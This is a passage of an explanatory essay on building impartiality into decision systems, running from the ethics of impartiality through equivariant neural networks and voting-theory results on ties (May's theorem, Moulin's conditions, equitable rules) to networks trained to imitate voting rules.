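# Impartiality by Design or by Training: Building Symmetry into Decision Systems

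## What impartiality and symmetry mean, and two ways to secure them

A decision system, whether a voting rule, a formula or a trained computer model, is impartial when its treatment of people depends only on the relevant facts about them, not on who they are. Suppose a benefits office scores the needs of two claimants, Ruth and Omar, from 0 to 10, and a program uses the scores to divide £100 between them. If Ruth scores 6 and Omar 2, the program might pay Ruth £70 and Omar £30. If their scores were swapped, an impartial program would pay Ruth £30 and Omar £70. The order of their names on the form would not affect the payments.

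Once someone has decided what impartiality requires, the office can get this behaviour in two ways. It can build the program so that no setting of its adjustable numbers could favour the first claimant over the second. This symmetry is built in. Or it can train the program with examples of even-handed treatment, or with rewards for it, and hope that the program also treats new cases even-handedly. This trained symmetry may hold only approximately.

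### Impartiality in ethics

The philosopher Bernard Gert defined impartiality relative to a group and a respect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) explains, an agent is impartial toward a group in some respect if the agent's actions in that respect are not influenced by which members gain or lose. The benefits program could therefore be impartial about the order of names but partial about postcodes. An impartial choice in this sense can still be wrong. A parent who has promised an heirloom to one son and then tosses a coin for it chooses impartially between the sons, but wrongs the one who was promised it, because the coin toss takes no account of the promise.

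Three accounts describe moral impartiality in more detail. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* that if an action is right for one person and wrong for another, some difference in their natures or circumstances must explain it, beyond the fact that they are different people. His second principle is that, from the standpoint of the universe, one person's good matters as much as anyone else's. On this view, if a pound would do Ruth and Omar equal good, it counts the same whichever of them gets it. If it would do Omar more good, that is a reason to give it to him.

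R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century Oxford philosopher, reached a similar view through the logic of the word "ought". He called moral judgments universalizable, meaning that whoever makes one must make the same judgment about every case with the same general features, and the identities of the people involved do not count as general features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* retells his example of a chain of debts. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If B says "I ought to put A into prison", B accepts a principle under which C ought to put B into prison, which B is unlikely to want. Hare later argued that anyone who makes moral judgments in earnest must give equal weight to everybody's preferences. Many philosophers doubted that this conclusion could follow from the meaning of a word.

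The economist John Harsanyi explained impartiality through an imagined observer who has an equal chance of being anyone affected, complete with that person's tastes. On his account, one outcome is better than another if this observer would prefer it. If one division leaves Ruth with 10 units of well-being and Omar with none, and another does the reverse, the observer faces the same gamble in both, so the two are equally good. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state this as a Principle of Impartiality: outcomes that differ only in who has which level of well-being are equally good.

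On all three accounts, a mere change of persons should not change the verdict. Methods that meet this requirement can still give different verdicts. Suppose Ruth and Omar could have 5 units of well-being each, or one could have 10 and the other nothing. Adding up well-being gives 10 both times, a tie. Adding up square roots, which gives extra weight to the worse off, yields about 4.5 for the equal outcome and 3.2 for the unequal one. Both methods give the same totals if Ruth and Omar swap places, but only the second gives the office a reason to choose the equal outcome. Sidgwick acknowledged that the precept of impartiality does not settle which rules people should apply impartially.

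A more serious problem is that the test may allow plainly unfair rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a racist passes the least demanding version of universalizability by sincerely believing that the well-being of one race matters more and that everyone, including the people harmed, should accept this. Under stricter versions, the racist must also be willing to accept the judgment in the victim's place, or be able to will it as a universal law without contradiction. Other philosophers object that impartiality can demand too much, because morality sometimes permits or requires favouring one's own family.

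### Symmetry, invariance and equivariance

The shared idea has an exact mathematical form. The input is x, here the pair of scores (6, 2), and a relabelling is g, here the swap that turns (6, 2) into (2, 6). The symmetry group is the set of relabellings that a rule must respect. It always includes the relabelling that changes nothing, and applying one member after another always gives a member of the group. The group that matters most often is the set of all reorderings of N items, which *Deep Learning with Sets and Point Clouds* (2016) uses. It has two members for two claimants, six for three, and 3,628,800 for ten.

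A rule f is invariant if relabelling the input leaves the output as it was:

f(gx) = f(x)

It is equivariant if relabelling the input relabels the output in the same way:

f(gx) = g f(x)

The office needs both. A decision about whether to add emergency money to the fund should be invariant, since it concerns the pair as a whole. The division of the £100 should be equivariant, because each payment has to follow its claimant. If f(6, 2) = (70, 30), equivariance requires f(2, 6) = (30, 70). An invariant division would pay £70 to whoever is listed first on the form, regardless of need. Equivariance also requires equal payments for equal scores. When both claimants score 4, swapping them leaves the input unchanged, so it must leave the payments unchanged too, and each claimant must get £50.

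Harsanyi's principle is an invariance because it concerns how good an outcome is overall, but it still leads to an equivariant division. If the value of an outcome does not depend on who is who, and one division is best when Ruth scores 6 and Omar scores 2, then the same division with their shares swapped is best when their scores are swapped.

Voting theory has names for one case of each property. Suppose the benefit is now a single place in a hostel, and a panel of three votes on whether Ruth or Omar should have it. Anonymity means that swapping the voters does not change the result, so two votes for Ruth and one for Omar produce the same winner whichever members cast them. Anonymity is an invariance, and a chair whose vote counted three times would break it. Neutrality means that renaming the candidates renames the winner in the same way, so if every vote for Ruth became a vote for Omar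 and vice versa, a win for Ruth would become a win for Omar. Neutrality is an equivariance, and a rule that gave Ruth the place unless the panel was unanimous for Omar would break it. Majority rule has both properties, which are among the premises of May's theorem.

### Building the symmetry in

The simplest way to guarantee equivariance is to share weights, the adjustable numbers by which a program multiplies its inputs. Let Ruth's score be x₁ and Omar's x₂, and let the program compute

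- Ruth's payment = 50 + a x₁ + b x₂
- Omar's payment = 50 + c x₁ + d x₂

For swapped scores to always produce swapped payments, a must equal d and b must equal c. That leaves two weights, one for a claimant's own score and one for the other claimant's. Setting them to 5 and −5 gives Ruth 50 + 30 − 10 = £70 and Omar 50 − 30 + 10 = £30. A rule with other values may still be bad, but no values can make it favour whoever is listed first on the form.

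*Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) proves the general version for a standard neural network layer, which applies a table of weights to its inputs and then a fixed curve to each result. With M inputs, the layer is equivariant under every reordering if and only if its weights have the form λI + γ11ᵀ. Each item's output then gives its own value the weight λ + γ and every other item's value the weight γ. For Ruth and Omar, λ is 10 and γ is −5. A hundred claimants would need two weights instead of 10,000. When each claimant has several facts instead of one score, the corresponding layer in *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* (2020) adds one linear function of the claimant's own record to another of the sum of everyone else's.

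Symmetric pooling secures invariance. The program applies one function φ to each claimant separately, adds up or averages the results, and passes the total to a second function ρ:

f(x) = ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂))

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so anything computed from the sum does not either. For the emergency money, let φ square each score and let ρ approve a top-up when the total exceeds 35. Scores of 6 and 2, in either order, give 36 + 4 = 40 and a top-up, while scores of 4 and 4 give 16 + 16 = 32 and no top-up. Both pairs of scores add up to 8, but adding the squares instead lets the office respond to one severe need.

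Zaheer and colleagues proved that when the items come from a countable collection, such as whole-number scores, every order-invariant function has this form for some φ and ρ, so in principle the form excludes no useful rules. For items that vary continuously, they proved this only for sets of a fixed size. Designers can also stack equivariant layers, since each layer preserves the symmetry, and add a pooling step at the end. The survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) traces this pattern back to *Deep Sets*.

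Zaheer and colleagues' network performed well, but it was not always the best. They trained it to add up sets of at most ten digits, and did the same with two recurrent networks, which process their input in order. On sets of up to 100 digits, their network was far more accurate than the recurrent ones. The task suited it, since the right answer was a sum and the network computes a sum as one of its steps. It scored about 90% at recognising three-dimensional objects from 5,000 surface points, while the best rival system, which worked from a grid of small cubes instead, scored 95.5%.

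Group averaging works on a finished program, even a lopsided one. Suppose that the office has bought a program that pays the first claimant 50 + 6x₁ − 4x₂ and gives the second the rest. With Ruth first and scores of 6 and 2, it pays Ruth £78 and Omar £22. With Omar first it pays Omar £38 and Ruth £62, so Ruth loses £16 by standing second. To average over the group, the office runs the program on both orders, matches each payment to its claimant again, and takes the mean:

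- Ruth: (78 + 62) / 2 = £70
- Omar: (22 + 38) / 2 = £30

The averaged program is equivariant for every pair of scores, whatever the original did. Averaging over every ordering takes two runs for two claimants, but more than three million for ten. Designers can reduce the computation by averaging over a few items at a time, which is called Janossy pooling. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) notes that taking one item at a time gives the sum used in *Deep Sets*.

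### Training for the symmetry

The other way is to train a program to be symmetric when its design doesn't guarantee it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the program's answers are. Developers can add a penalty to the loss for breaking the symmetry, such as the squared difference between f(gx) and g f(x). For the program the office bought, f(2, 6) is (38, 62), whereas swapping the payments in f(6, 2) gives (22, 78). Each payment differs by 16, so the penalty is 16² + 16² = 512. Developers also choose how heavily the penalty counts. If it counts for little, the trained program may still show some favouritism where that improves its fit elsewhere.

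Data augmentation changes the training examples but not the loss. For every past case in which scores of 6 and 2 led to payments of £70 and £30, the developers add a mirror case in which 2 and 6 lead to £30 and £70. With human feedback, reviewers compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one, and developers train the program to produce the kind of output they choose, so no correct answers are needed. If reviewers dislike outputs that favour the first claimant, the program should learn to avoid them, at least in cases like those the reviewers judged.

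All three methods act on particular cases, and a program can be faultless on those and unfair on the next. Suppose that in every past case the two scores happened to add up to 8. The developers add all the mirror images, train the program, and obtain this rule for the first claimant, with the rest going to the second:

34 + 7x₁ − 3x₂

The weights are plainly unequal, yet on every training case the rule agrees exactly with the even-handed one, 50 + 5x₁ − 5x₂.

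| Scores (first, second) | Even-handed rule | Trained program | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 | £70, £30 | £70, £30 | Yes |
| 2, 6 | £30, £70 | £30, £70 | Yes |
| 4, 4 | £50, £50 | £50, £50 | Yes |
| 9, 5 | £70, £30 | £82, £18 | No |
| 5, 9 | £30, £70 | £42, £58 | No |
| 8, 8 | £50, £50 | £66, £34 | No |

The symmetry penalty is zero on the training data, so the developers get no warning, and reviewers who checked only similar cases would find no problem. But when two claimants both score 8, the one in first position gets nearly twice as much.

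More varied data would fix this program. It has only three adjustable numbers, and one extra case whose scores do not add up to 8 would determine all of them. A large neural network may have billions, so many more settings can fit the examples yet give different answers on other inputs. Training on more varied data usually makes failures of symmetry rarer, and tests on new cases can estimate how rare, but neither guarantees that they never happen. Sharing weights or averaging over the group rules them out for every input.

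These methods guarantee only symmetry. A program that always paid the *less* needy claimant £70 would be perfectly equivariant, and so would one that used facts it ought to ignore. For example, the office's records might also list each claimant's district, and the program might move £10 from a southern claimant to a northern one. With scores of 6 and 2, Ruth in the north would get £80 and Omar in the south £20. Swapping their complete records would swap the payments, as equivariance requires, but swapping only their districts would reduce Ruth's payment to £60. If the district should not matter, the office has to add the district swap to the symmetry group. But if the money is for heating and northern winters are colder, the district may be relevant, and adding that swap would erase a difference the office ought to respect. Designers cannot use a theorem about equivariance to determine whether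 the district is relevant, and if they build in the wrong symmetry, training on more data will not remove it.

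## Tied elections: what treating everyone alike rules out

When a panel of three voted on whether Ruth or Omar should have the hostel place, majority rule treated the voters alike and the candidates alike. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for two candidates that does both and meets one more modest condition. But majority rule can end in a tie, and no rule that treats voters alike and candidates alike can turn every tie into a win.

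### May's theorem

May let each voter back a candidate or abstain, and he counted a tie as a possible result. He also required positive responsiveness. *Formalizing May's Theorem* (Li, 2022) defines this to mean that if Ruth is winning or tied, and one voter moves towards her while nobody else changes, then Ruth must win. A voter moves towards Ruth by withdrawing a vote for Omar or by casting one for Ruth, so one such change breaks any tie.

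By May's theorem, a rule is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive if and only if it is majority rule, under which the candidate with more votes wins and equal numbers give a tie. Majority rule clearly meets the three conditions. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) sketches a short proof of the converse in two cases. Both cases rely on anonymity, which means the result can depend only on how many people voted each way.

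Suppose Ruth and Omar have four votes each, and we swap their names on every ballot. Neutrality requires that a win for Ruth become a win for Omar. But each candidate still has four votes, so anonymity requires that the result stay the same. Only a tie meets both requirements.

Now suppose that Ruth has five votes and Omar three, but Omar wins or ties. Swapping the names shows that Ruth must win or tie whenever she has three votes and Omar has five. If two of Ruth's supporters in the original vote switch to Omar, who was already winning or tied, he wins outright by positive responsiveness. But Ruth now has three votes and Omar five, so she must win or tie. This is a contradiction, so Ruth must have won the original vote. The same argument works for any lead.

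Li checked the theorem with Coq, a program that verifies proofs. May's paper listed a fourth condition, decisiveness, which requires exactly one result for every set of votes. Li left it out, as many later authors do, because any mathematical function meets it.

If a designer drops one of the three conditions, other rules become possible. Dropping anonymity would allow the chair's triple vote, and dropping neutrality would allow a rule that gives Ruth the place whenever the votes are level. Dropping only responsiveness would allow a rule that always declares a tie, or one that elects whoever has *fewer* votes. May's conditions don't account for how much the decision matters to each person. Ruth wins by five votes to three even if her supporters only slightly prefer her and Omar's desperately prefer him.

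### Why a symmetric rule cannot choose between equals

The four-all vote is an instance of a general limit. Let f be an equivariant rule, so that f(gx) = g f(x), and suppose that some relabelling g leaves the input x exactly as it was. Then gx = x, and

f(x) = f(gx) = g f(x)

Any relabelling that leaves the input unchanged must therefore leave the output unchanged too. This is why two claimants with equal scores each had to get £50 of the £100. A hostel place cannot be split, and if Ruth and Omar are tied for it, the rule cannot output "Ruth wins", because swapping their names would change that result.

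Lawrence, Xie and Smidt, in *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), derive the same limit for equivariant neural networks, which can never produce a single output less symmetric than their input. More training does not help, because this is true for every setting of the weights. The limit applies to networks that learn voting rules as much as to rules that people write.

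In the smallest example, one voter ranks Ruth above Omar and a second ranks Omar above Ruth. Suppose a rule picks Ruth. If the candidates swap names on the ballots, neutrality requires the rule to pick Omar. But the new ballots are the old ones with the voters exchanged, so anonymity requires it to still pick Ruth. The same contradiction follows if the rule picks Omar at the start. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) calls this conflict between anonymity, neutrality and always naming one winner the ANR impossibility. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) uses it to introduce impossibility results.

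An odd number of voters prevents ties between two candidates, provided that nobody abstains, but not among three. Let Leila apply for the hostel place as well, and let the three panel members rank the candidates like this:

- Ruth, Omar, Leila
- Omar, Leila, Ruth
- Leila, Ruth, Omar

This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. Two of the three voters prefer Ruth to Omar, two prefer Omar to Leila, and two prefer Leila to Ruth. If we rename Ruth as Omar, Omar as Leila and Leila as Ruth, the first ballot becomes the second, the second becomes the third and the third becomes the first, so the panel's three ballots are the same as before. An anonymous, neutral rule would have to pick a winner whose name stays the same, but all three names change, so no such rule can pick a single winner.

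Ranking all the candidates is even harder than choosing a winner. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) proves that if any symmetry of the ballots swaps even two candidates, no symmetric rule can produce a complete ranking without ties. Suppose there are two voters, and one ranks Ruth, Omar, Leila while the other ranks Ruth, Leila, Omar. Ruth can win without favouritism, but nothing in the ballots justifies putting Omar second rather than Leila.

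### When a winner is always possible

For some numbers of voters and candidates, this problem never arises. Let n be the number of voters and m the number of candidates, with every voter ranking all the candidates. The economist Hervé Moulin found two conditions in the early 1980s, which later authors have sometimes confused with each other.

One applies to rules that are also efficient, meaning that they never elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below some other candidate. Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*, give Moulin's result: an efficient, anonymous and neutral rule that always names one winner exists if and only if

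gcd(n, m!) = 1

In other words, no whole number from 2 to m divides n. With two candidates, this holds for any odd number of voters. With ten candidates, n must not be divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, which is true of about 23% of whole numbers.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that a prime p, no larger than m, divides n. Suppose also that every voter ranks the same p candidates above the rest, and ranks the rest in the same order. The voters form p equal groups, and each group ranks the top p candidates in a different rotation of one order, as in the Condorcet cycle. Rotating those candidates leaves the collection of ballots unchanged, so none of them can win. Every voter ranks the remaining candidates below them, so an efficient rule cannot elect any of the remaining candidates either.

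Without the demand for efficiency, a rule can avoid the impossibility by electing one of the low-ranked candidates whom the rotation leaves in place. Xia reports the weaker condition that an anonymous and neutral rule with a single winner exists unless m is a sum of divisors of n greater than 1, with repeats allowed. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) gives a proof that uses symmetry groups.

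The sum matters because a winner is now impossible only if a relabelling moves *every* candidate while leaving the collection of ballots unchanged. Suppose there are six voters and five candidates, A to E. Here 5 = 2 + 3, and both 2 and 3 divide 6. Let a relabelling swap A with B and rotate C, D and E. If the first voter ranks the candidates alphabetically and each later voter applies the relabelling to the previous ballot, the sixth application restores the first ballot. The relabelling therefore leaves the six ballots unchanged as a collection but moves every candidate, so no winner is possible.

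The two conditions come apart for two voters and three candidates. Since gcd(2, 6) = 2, no efficient rule exists. But the only divisor of 2 above 1 is 2 itself, and no sum of 2s makes 3, so a rule without the efficiency requirement does exist. One such rule works as follows. If exactly one candidate holds the same place on both ballots, elect that candidate. Otherwise, elect the candidate with the best average place. If the first voter ranks Ruth, Omar, Leila, the possibilities are:

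| Second voter's ranking | Same place on both ballots | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, Omar, Leila | All three | Ruth |
| Ruth, Leila, Omar | Ruth | Ruth |
| Omar, Ruth, Leila | Leila | Leila |
| Leila, Omar, Ruth | Omar | Omar |
| Omar, Leila, Ruth | Nobody | Omar |
| Leila, Ruth, Omar | Nobody | Ruth |

The rule uses neither the voters' identities nor the candidates' names, and it always produces a winner. But in the third row it elects Leila, whom both voters rank last. Any other anonymous and neutral rule with a single winner would also have to elect her, because swapping Ruth and Omar exchanges the two ballots and leaves only Leila in place. Feys states the gcd condition without mentioning efficiency, and this example shows that the condition is too strict in that form.

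With three candidates and four voters, a rule again exists, but not an efficient one. Neither kind exists with three or six voters, because the number of voters is divisible by 3, while both exist with five or seven.

Large public elections fail the test almost automatically, because voters can usually leave candidates off their ballots. In New York City's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, voters could rank up to five of 13 candidates. Xia proves that in such an election the impossibility holds for every electorate of at least m²/2 voters, which means 85 or more when there are 13 candidates. For instance, 85 people might each name one candidate, giving six candidates 13 votes each and the other seven one vote each. The six leaders are then interchangeable, as are the other seven.

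These theorems establish whether ballots can force a tie, not how often they do. If everyone chose between two candidates by tossing a coin, two voters would tie half the time, 100 voters about 8% of the time, and a million voters about once in 1,250 elections. Ties are therefore routine in small committees, but a city might go centuries without one.

### Breaking ties without more favouritism than necessary

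A committee can report the tie, as in May's version of majority rule. That is enough if the committee can postpone the decision or offer two places. If it must name one winner, it has to break the tie using something other than the ballots.

Two common methods of settling ties each violate one of the symmetries. A fixed list of candidates, such as alphabetical order, violates neutrality, and a designated voter whose ranking decides ties violates anonymity. Bubboloni and Gori show that a committee with a president can always reach a single winner while treating all its other members alike and all the candidates alike. The president ranks the candidates in strict order, so any renaming that moves a candidate changes the president's ballot. Exchanging ballots among the other members can't undo that change, so no symmetry remains that would force a tie. The drawback is that the president has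 more power than anyone else.

Another option is to collect more information. Feys describes the 2010 Wimbledon match between John Isner and Nicolas Mahut, whose final set ended 70–68. Wimbledon later introduced a short playoff at 12–12 in the final set. The score doesn't separate the players at that point, so the playoff provides new evidence. The hostel could likewise ask which candidate has been homeless longer. Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, use a comparable method for neural networks. They leave the equivariant network unchanged and add an input that distinguishes the options.

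Designers can also limit how often they break the symmetry, since many tie-breaking rules favour someone unnecessarily. Suppose a committee uses the Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. One voter ranks Ruth, Omar, Leila and the other ranks Leila, Omar, Ruth, so each candidate has two points. An alphabetical tie-break elects Leila because of her name. But swapping Ruth's and Leila's names turns each ballot into the other and leaves Omar in second place on both, so the committee could elect Omar without favouring any name. If the second voter had ranked Omar, Ruth, Leila instead, Ruth and Omar would tie with three points each, and any choice between them would be arbitrary.

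Xia calls a set of ballots problematic, under a given rule, if for every tied winner some relabelling moves that winner but leaves the ballots unchanged. A *most equitable* version of the rule keeps anonymity, neutrality and a single winner on all other ballots, and Xia proves that every anonymous and neutral rule has one. To build it, Xia sorts all possible elections into families whose members differ only in the names of voters and candidates, and picks one election in each family as the model. If the model has a tied winner who stays in place under every relabelling that leaves its ballots unchanged, that candidate is elected, and the winner is renamed to match in the rest of the family. Listing all the families would take too long when there are many candidates, but Xia gives an efficient algorithm for elections in which voters rank everyone. It renames the candidates to put the ballots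 into a standard form, picks the winner there, and reverses the renaming.

Feys groups tied candidates into blocks, putting two in the same block if some symmetry of the ballots turns one into the other. The ballots determine these blocks completely, but a full ranking also requires arbitrary choices about how to order the candidates within each block and how to order the tied blocks. Feys proves that every strict tie-breaking rule that keeps blocks together amounts to these blocks plus a set of such choices.

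Feys goes too far in regarding all of these choices as equally arbitrary. In one of the paper's examples, eight voters rank four candidates, with a and b forming one block and c and d another. Feys counts eight acceptable rankings and holds that none is better justified than the rest. But all eight voters rank both a and b above both c and d, so putting their block first is not arbitrary, though choosing between a and b is. A committee can learn from the symmetry argument which distinctions the ballots cannot support, but not how to use the ones they do support.

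### Is a lottery impartial?

Drawing lots makes the chances symmetric instead of the result. *Neural Network Symmetrisation in Concrete Settings* (2024) defines a random rule as equivariant if relabelling the input relabels the output probabilities in the same way. When Ruth and Omar tie, a fair coin meets this condition because swapping them leaves the chances at (½, ½), even though only one of them gets the place. Group averaging a rule that breaks ties in favour of whoever is listed first also gives each candidate one half. If the committee treats that number as a probability, the result is the same lottery.

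On Gert's definition, the toss is impartial between Ruth and Omar, since who they are has no influence on who gains. It is also fairer over time than alphabetical order. If they tied 20 times, alphabetical order would favour Omar every time, while a coin would give each ten wins on average.

On Harsanyi's view, if Ruth and Omar would benefit equally, an official who just picked Ruth would produce as good an outcome as the coin. The case for the coin must therefore rest on the procedure, which gives each candidate a real chance and gives the official no opportunity to act on a hidden preference.

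Symmetry alone does not determine which lottery to hold. When one voter ranks Ruth, Omar, Leila and the other ranks Omar, Ruth, Leila, symmetry requires Ruth and Omar to have the same chance, p. Leila's chance is then 1 − 2p, which could be anything from zero to certainty. The reason to leave her out is efficiency. A committee could also draw one ballot at random and elect the candidate at the top. That treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, but a candidate who trails by five votes to three would still win three times in eight. A lottery is a good way to settle a tie between people with equal claims. When the claims are unequal, as with the promised heirloom, a lottery is unjust even though it is impartial.

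### Equal roles without full anonymity

So far, the symmetry group has included every reordering of the voters. A smaller group constrains the voting rule less, and the rule can still treat everyone equally in a recognisable sense. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) calls a rule equitable if, for any two voters, some reordering of the whole electorate puts the first in the second's position and never changes a result. Under such a rule, no voter has a special role like that of a chair.

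The main example resembles many parliamentary systems. Nine voters live in three counties of three, each county elects a representative by majority, and the representatives decide by majority. Suppose voters 1 to 5 support policy A and voters 6 to 9 support policy B. A wins the first county 3–0 and the second 2–1, so it wins overall. If voters 5 and 9 exchange votes, B wins the second and third counties 2–1 and therefore the election, although A still leads by five votes to four. The rule is not anonymous, but every voter has an equivalent role because the voters within a county are interchangeable and so are the counties.

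Smaller groups of voters can therefore control the result. A winning coalition is a set of people who get their way whenever they agree. Under majority rule it needs about half the electorate, but in the county example four voters out of nine are enough. With more layers, each made of groups of three, the share keeps falling. With ten layers there are 59,049 voters, and 1,024 of them, fewer than 2%, can decide the result.

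Another rule in *Equitable Voting Rules* arranges voters in a square grid. If all the voters in some row and some column agree, their choice wins, and otherwise the majority decides. Two such coalitions can't back different choices, because every row crosses every column. In a grid of 36 people, 11 can outvote the other 25. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that equitable rules with winning coalitions of about 2√n exist for every number of voters n, and that no equitable rule has a winning coalition smaller than √n. For 140 million voters, √n is nearly 12,000.

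The lower limit is easiest to see when n voters stand in a circle and the rule gives the same result if everyone moves round by the same number of places. Let S be a winning coalition. Moving it round by k places gives another winning coalition. Any two winning coalitions must share a member, since otherwise they could vote for opposite sides and both win. So for every k, two members of S must stand k places apart. There are n possible values of k and |S|² ordered pairs of members of S, so |S|² is at least n.

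Giving up full anonymity can also remove ties. Suppose six voters choose between Ruth and Omar and nobody abstains. With four or more votes, a candidate wins. Each 3–3 split sets one group of three against another, and there are ten such splits. The rule lists one group from each:

123, 124, 135, 146, 156, 236, 245, 256, 345, 346

In a 3–3 split, the candidate whose three supporters form a listed group wins. If voters 1, 2 and 3 support Ruth and the other three support Omar, Ruth wins. If voters 3 and 6 then exchange votes, Omar wins with voters 3, 4 and 5. Each voter belongs to five of the ten groups, and all six have equivalent roles. The earlier impossibility result does not apply, because no relabelling in this smaller symmetry group exchanges the two sides of a 3–3 split.

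Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026), in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules*, use this six-voter rule as an example and ask when something similar is possible. They require only that voters have equal influence, which they measure in two ways. The Banzhaf index is the chance that a voter decides the result if everyone else votes by tossing a coin. Under this measure, fair rules without ties exist for every number of voters except 2, 4 and 8. The Shapley–Shubik index is the chance that a voter turns a coalition into a winning one when voters join it in random order. Under this measure, the exceptions are 2, 4, 8, 16 and all higher powers of 2. Nobody has yet worked out which electorates allow fully equivalent roles, a question the mathematician John Isbell raised in 1960.

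Whether equal roles are enough is a moral question. A voter who does not know which position they will occupy has no reason to prefer one to another. But whoever assigns people to counties or committees can help one side win, as with gerrymandered districts. Full anonymity removes that power, and a slightly stronger requirement than equal roles often does too. Bartholdi and colleagues show that if every *pair* of voters must be able to take the positions of every other pair, then for almost all numbers of voters, majority rule is the only neutral and positively responsive rule left.

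### Infinite populations

For infinitely many people, full anonymity can conflict with an even more basic principle. The Pareto principle holds that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Number the people with all the integers, negative ones included, and let u(i) be the well-being of person i. Suppose that

u(i) = 1 if i ≥ 0, and u(i) = 0 if i < 0

In outcome v, each person has the well-being that the next person has in u, so v(i) = u(i + 1). Only who has which level changes, so by full anonymity u and v are equally good. But person −1 has 1 in v instead of 0, and everyone else has the same as in u, so by the Pareto principle v is better. Since v cannot be both better than u and equally good, no ranking of outcomes satisfies both principles.

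This cannot happen in a finite population, because rearranging people's levels of well-being leaves the total unchanged, so nobody can gain unless someone else loses. An obvious repair is to allow only relabellings that move finitely many people. This removes the contradiction and still lets any two people trade places. But anonymity then no longer implies that u and v are equally good, although they seem to differ only in who is who.

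Allowing more symmetries soon causes difficulty. The reflection that sends person i to position −i moves infinitely many people, but only by swapping them in pairs, so it can never make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The same is true of the reflection that sends i to 1 − i. But a symmetry group that contains both must also contain the result of applying the first and then the second, which sends i to i + 1, the shift that caused the contradiction. Anyone who accepts the Pareto principle can therefore admit either reflection but not both, and since the numbering of the people was arbitrary, nothing about the people themselves favours one over the other.

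## Neural networks trained to count votes

A committee could train a neural network to act as its voting rule instead of choosing one from a textbook. The network takes in the ballots and gives each candidate a probability of winning, but it is not automatically anonymous or neutral. Researchers have tried to secure both properties with shared weights, relabelled examples, penalties and group averaging. Because the two properties have exact definitions, the researchers could also measure how often each method failed.

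### How a network reads ballots

A network needs numbers, so programmers turn each ballot into zeros and ones. Suppose three voters rank Ruth, Omar and Leila. If Ruth is 1 0 0, Omar is 0 1 0 and Leila is 0 0 1, a ballot that ranks them in that order becomes

1 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1

Three ballots give 27 inputs. The first nine describe voter 1's ballot, the next nine voter 2's and the last nine voter 3's. Input 1 shows whether voter 1 ranks Ruth first, and inputs 10 and 19 show the same for voters 2 and 3.

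An ordinary network has a separate weight for every input. It could score Ruth as 3x₁ + x₁₀ + x₁₉ and Omar in the same way, which would give voter 1 three votes. If voter 1 ranks Ruth first and the other two rank Omar first, Ruth wins by 3 to 2. If voters 1 and 2 then swap ballots, Omar wins by 4 to 1. Training on examples from an anonymous rule pushes these weights towards equality, but rarely makes them exactly equal. The network also has separate weights for Ruth and Omar, so it may violate neutrality. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of learned voting and auction rules, warns about both problems.

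### Early networks that ignored who voted

In *Learning to Elect*, Anil and Bao (2021) removed the first danger by treating the ballots as a set. They tested three designs that give the same answer whatever order the ballots come in. One was the *Deep Sets* network, and the other two also compare ballots before pooling them. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network of similar size, with about ten million adjustable numbers.

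All four networks learned to copy plurality, which elects the candidate with the most first places. For the Borda count, the best set-based networks predicted the right winner 99% of the time and the ordinary one 95%. The gap was widest for the Kemeny rule, where the best set-based network scored 94% and the ordinary one 76%. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible, and it is very slow to compute exactly.

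The set-based networks, trained on at most 99 voters, could also copy the Borda count with up to 199, and the best still scored 99%. The ordinary network had 83,259 inputs, enough for only 99 ballots. But the built-in symmetry made little difference when Anil and Bao trained the networks to elect the candidate with the highest total benefit to voters. The set-based networks found that candidate 67% to 69% of the time and the ordinary network 67%.

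None of these networks was neutral. Anil and Bao point out that a designer could make them neutral by giving the network one record per candidate, listing where each voter ranked that candidate, and treating the candidates as the set. But each record would then list the voters in a fixed order, and anonymity would be lost, so they kept anonymity instead. They also note that some systems should take into account who is voting, such as a recommender system that serves the same people repeatedly, and that a designer can allow this by adding an identity number to each ballot.

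Another way to remove voters' identities is to count the ballots before giving them to the network. In *DeepVoting*, Matone, Abramowitz and colleagues (2024) used tables that show how many voters rank each candidate in each place, or how many prefer each candidate to each of the others. Exchanging two voters' ballots leaves these tables unchanged, and their size does not depend on the number of voters. However, neither kind of table contains enough information to determine the winner under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers that candidate's votes. A network given only one such table therefore cannot learn that rule perfectly.

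### Accurate networks that broke the symmetry

Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, compared built-in and trained symmetry directly, using three designs:

- A multilayer perceptron, the ordinary kind of network, reads all the ballots as one long list. With room for 77 voters and seven candidates it has 3,773 inputs, and about 480,000 of its 500,000 weights apply to a ballot in one particular position.
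- A convolutional network, a design used mainly for images, reads the ballots as a grid. It moves one small filter down each ballot and another across neighbouring ballots. The filters reuse their weights as they move, but the later layers still distinguish positions, so the order of the voters can matter.
- A word embedding classifier treats each complete ranking as a word and the election as a sentence. It turns each ranking into a list of numbers, averages these lists over all the voters, and passes the average to a small ordinary network.

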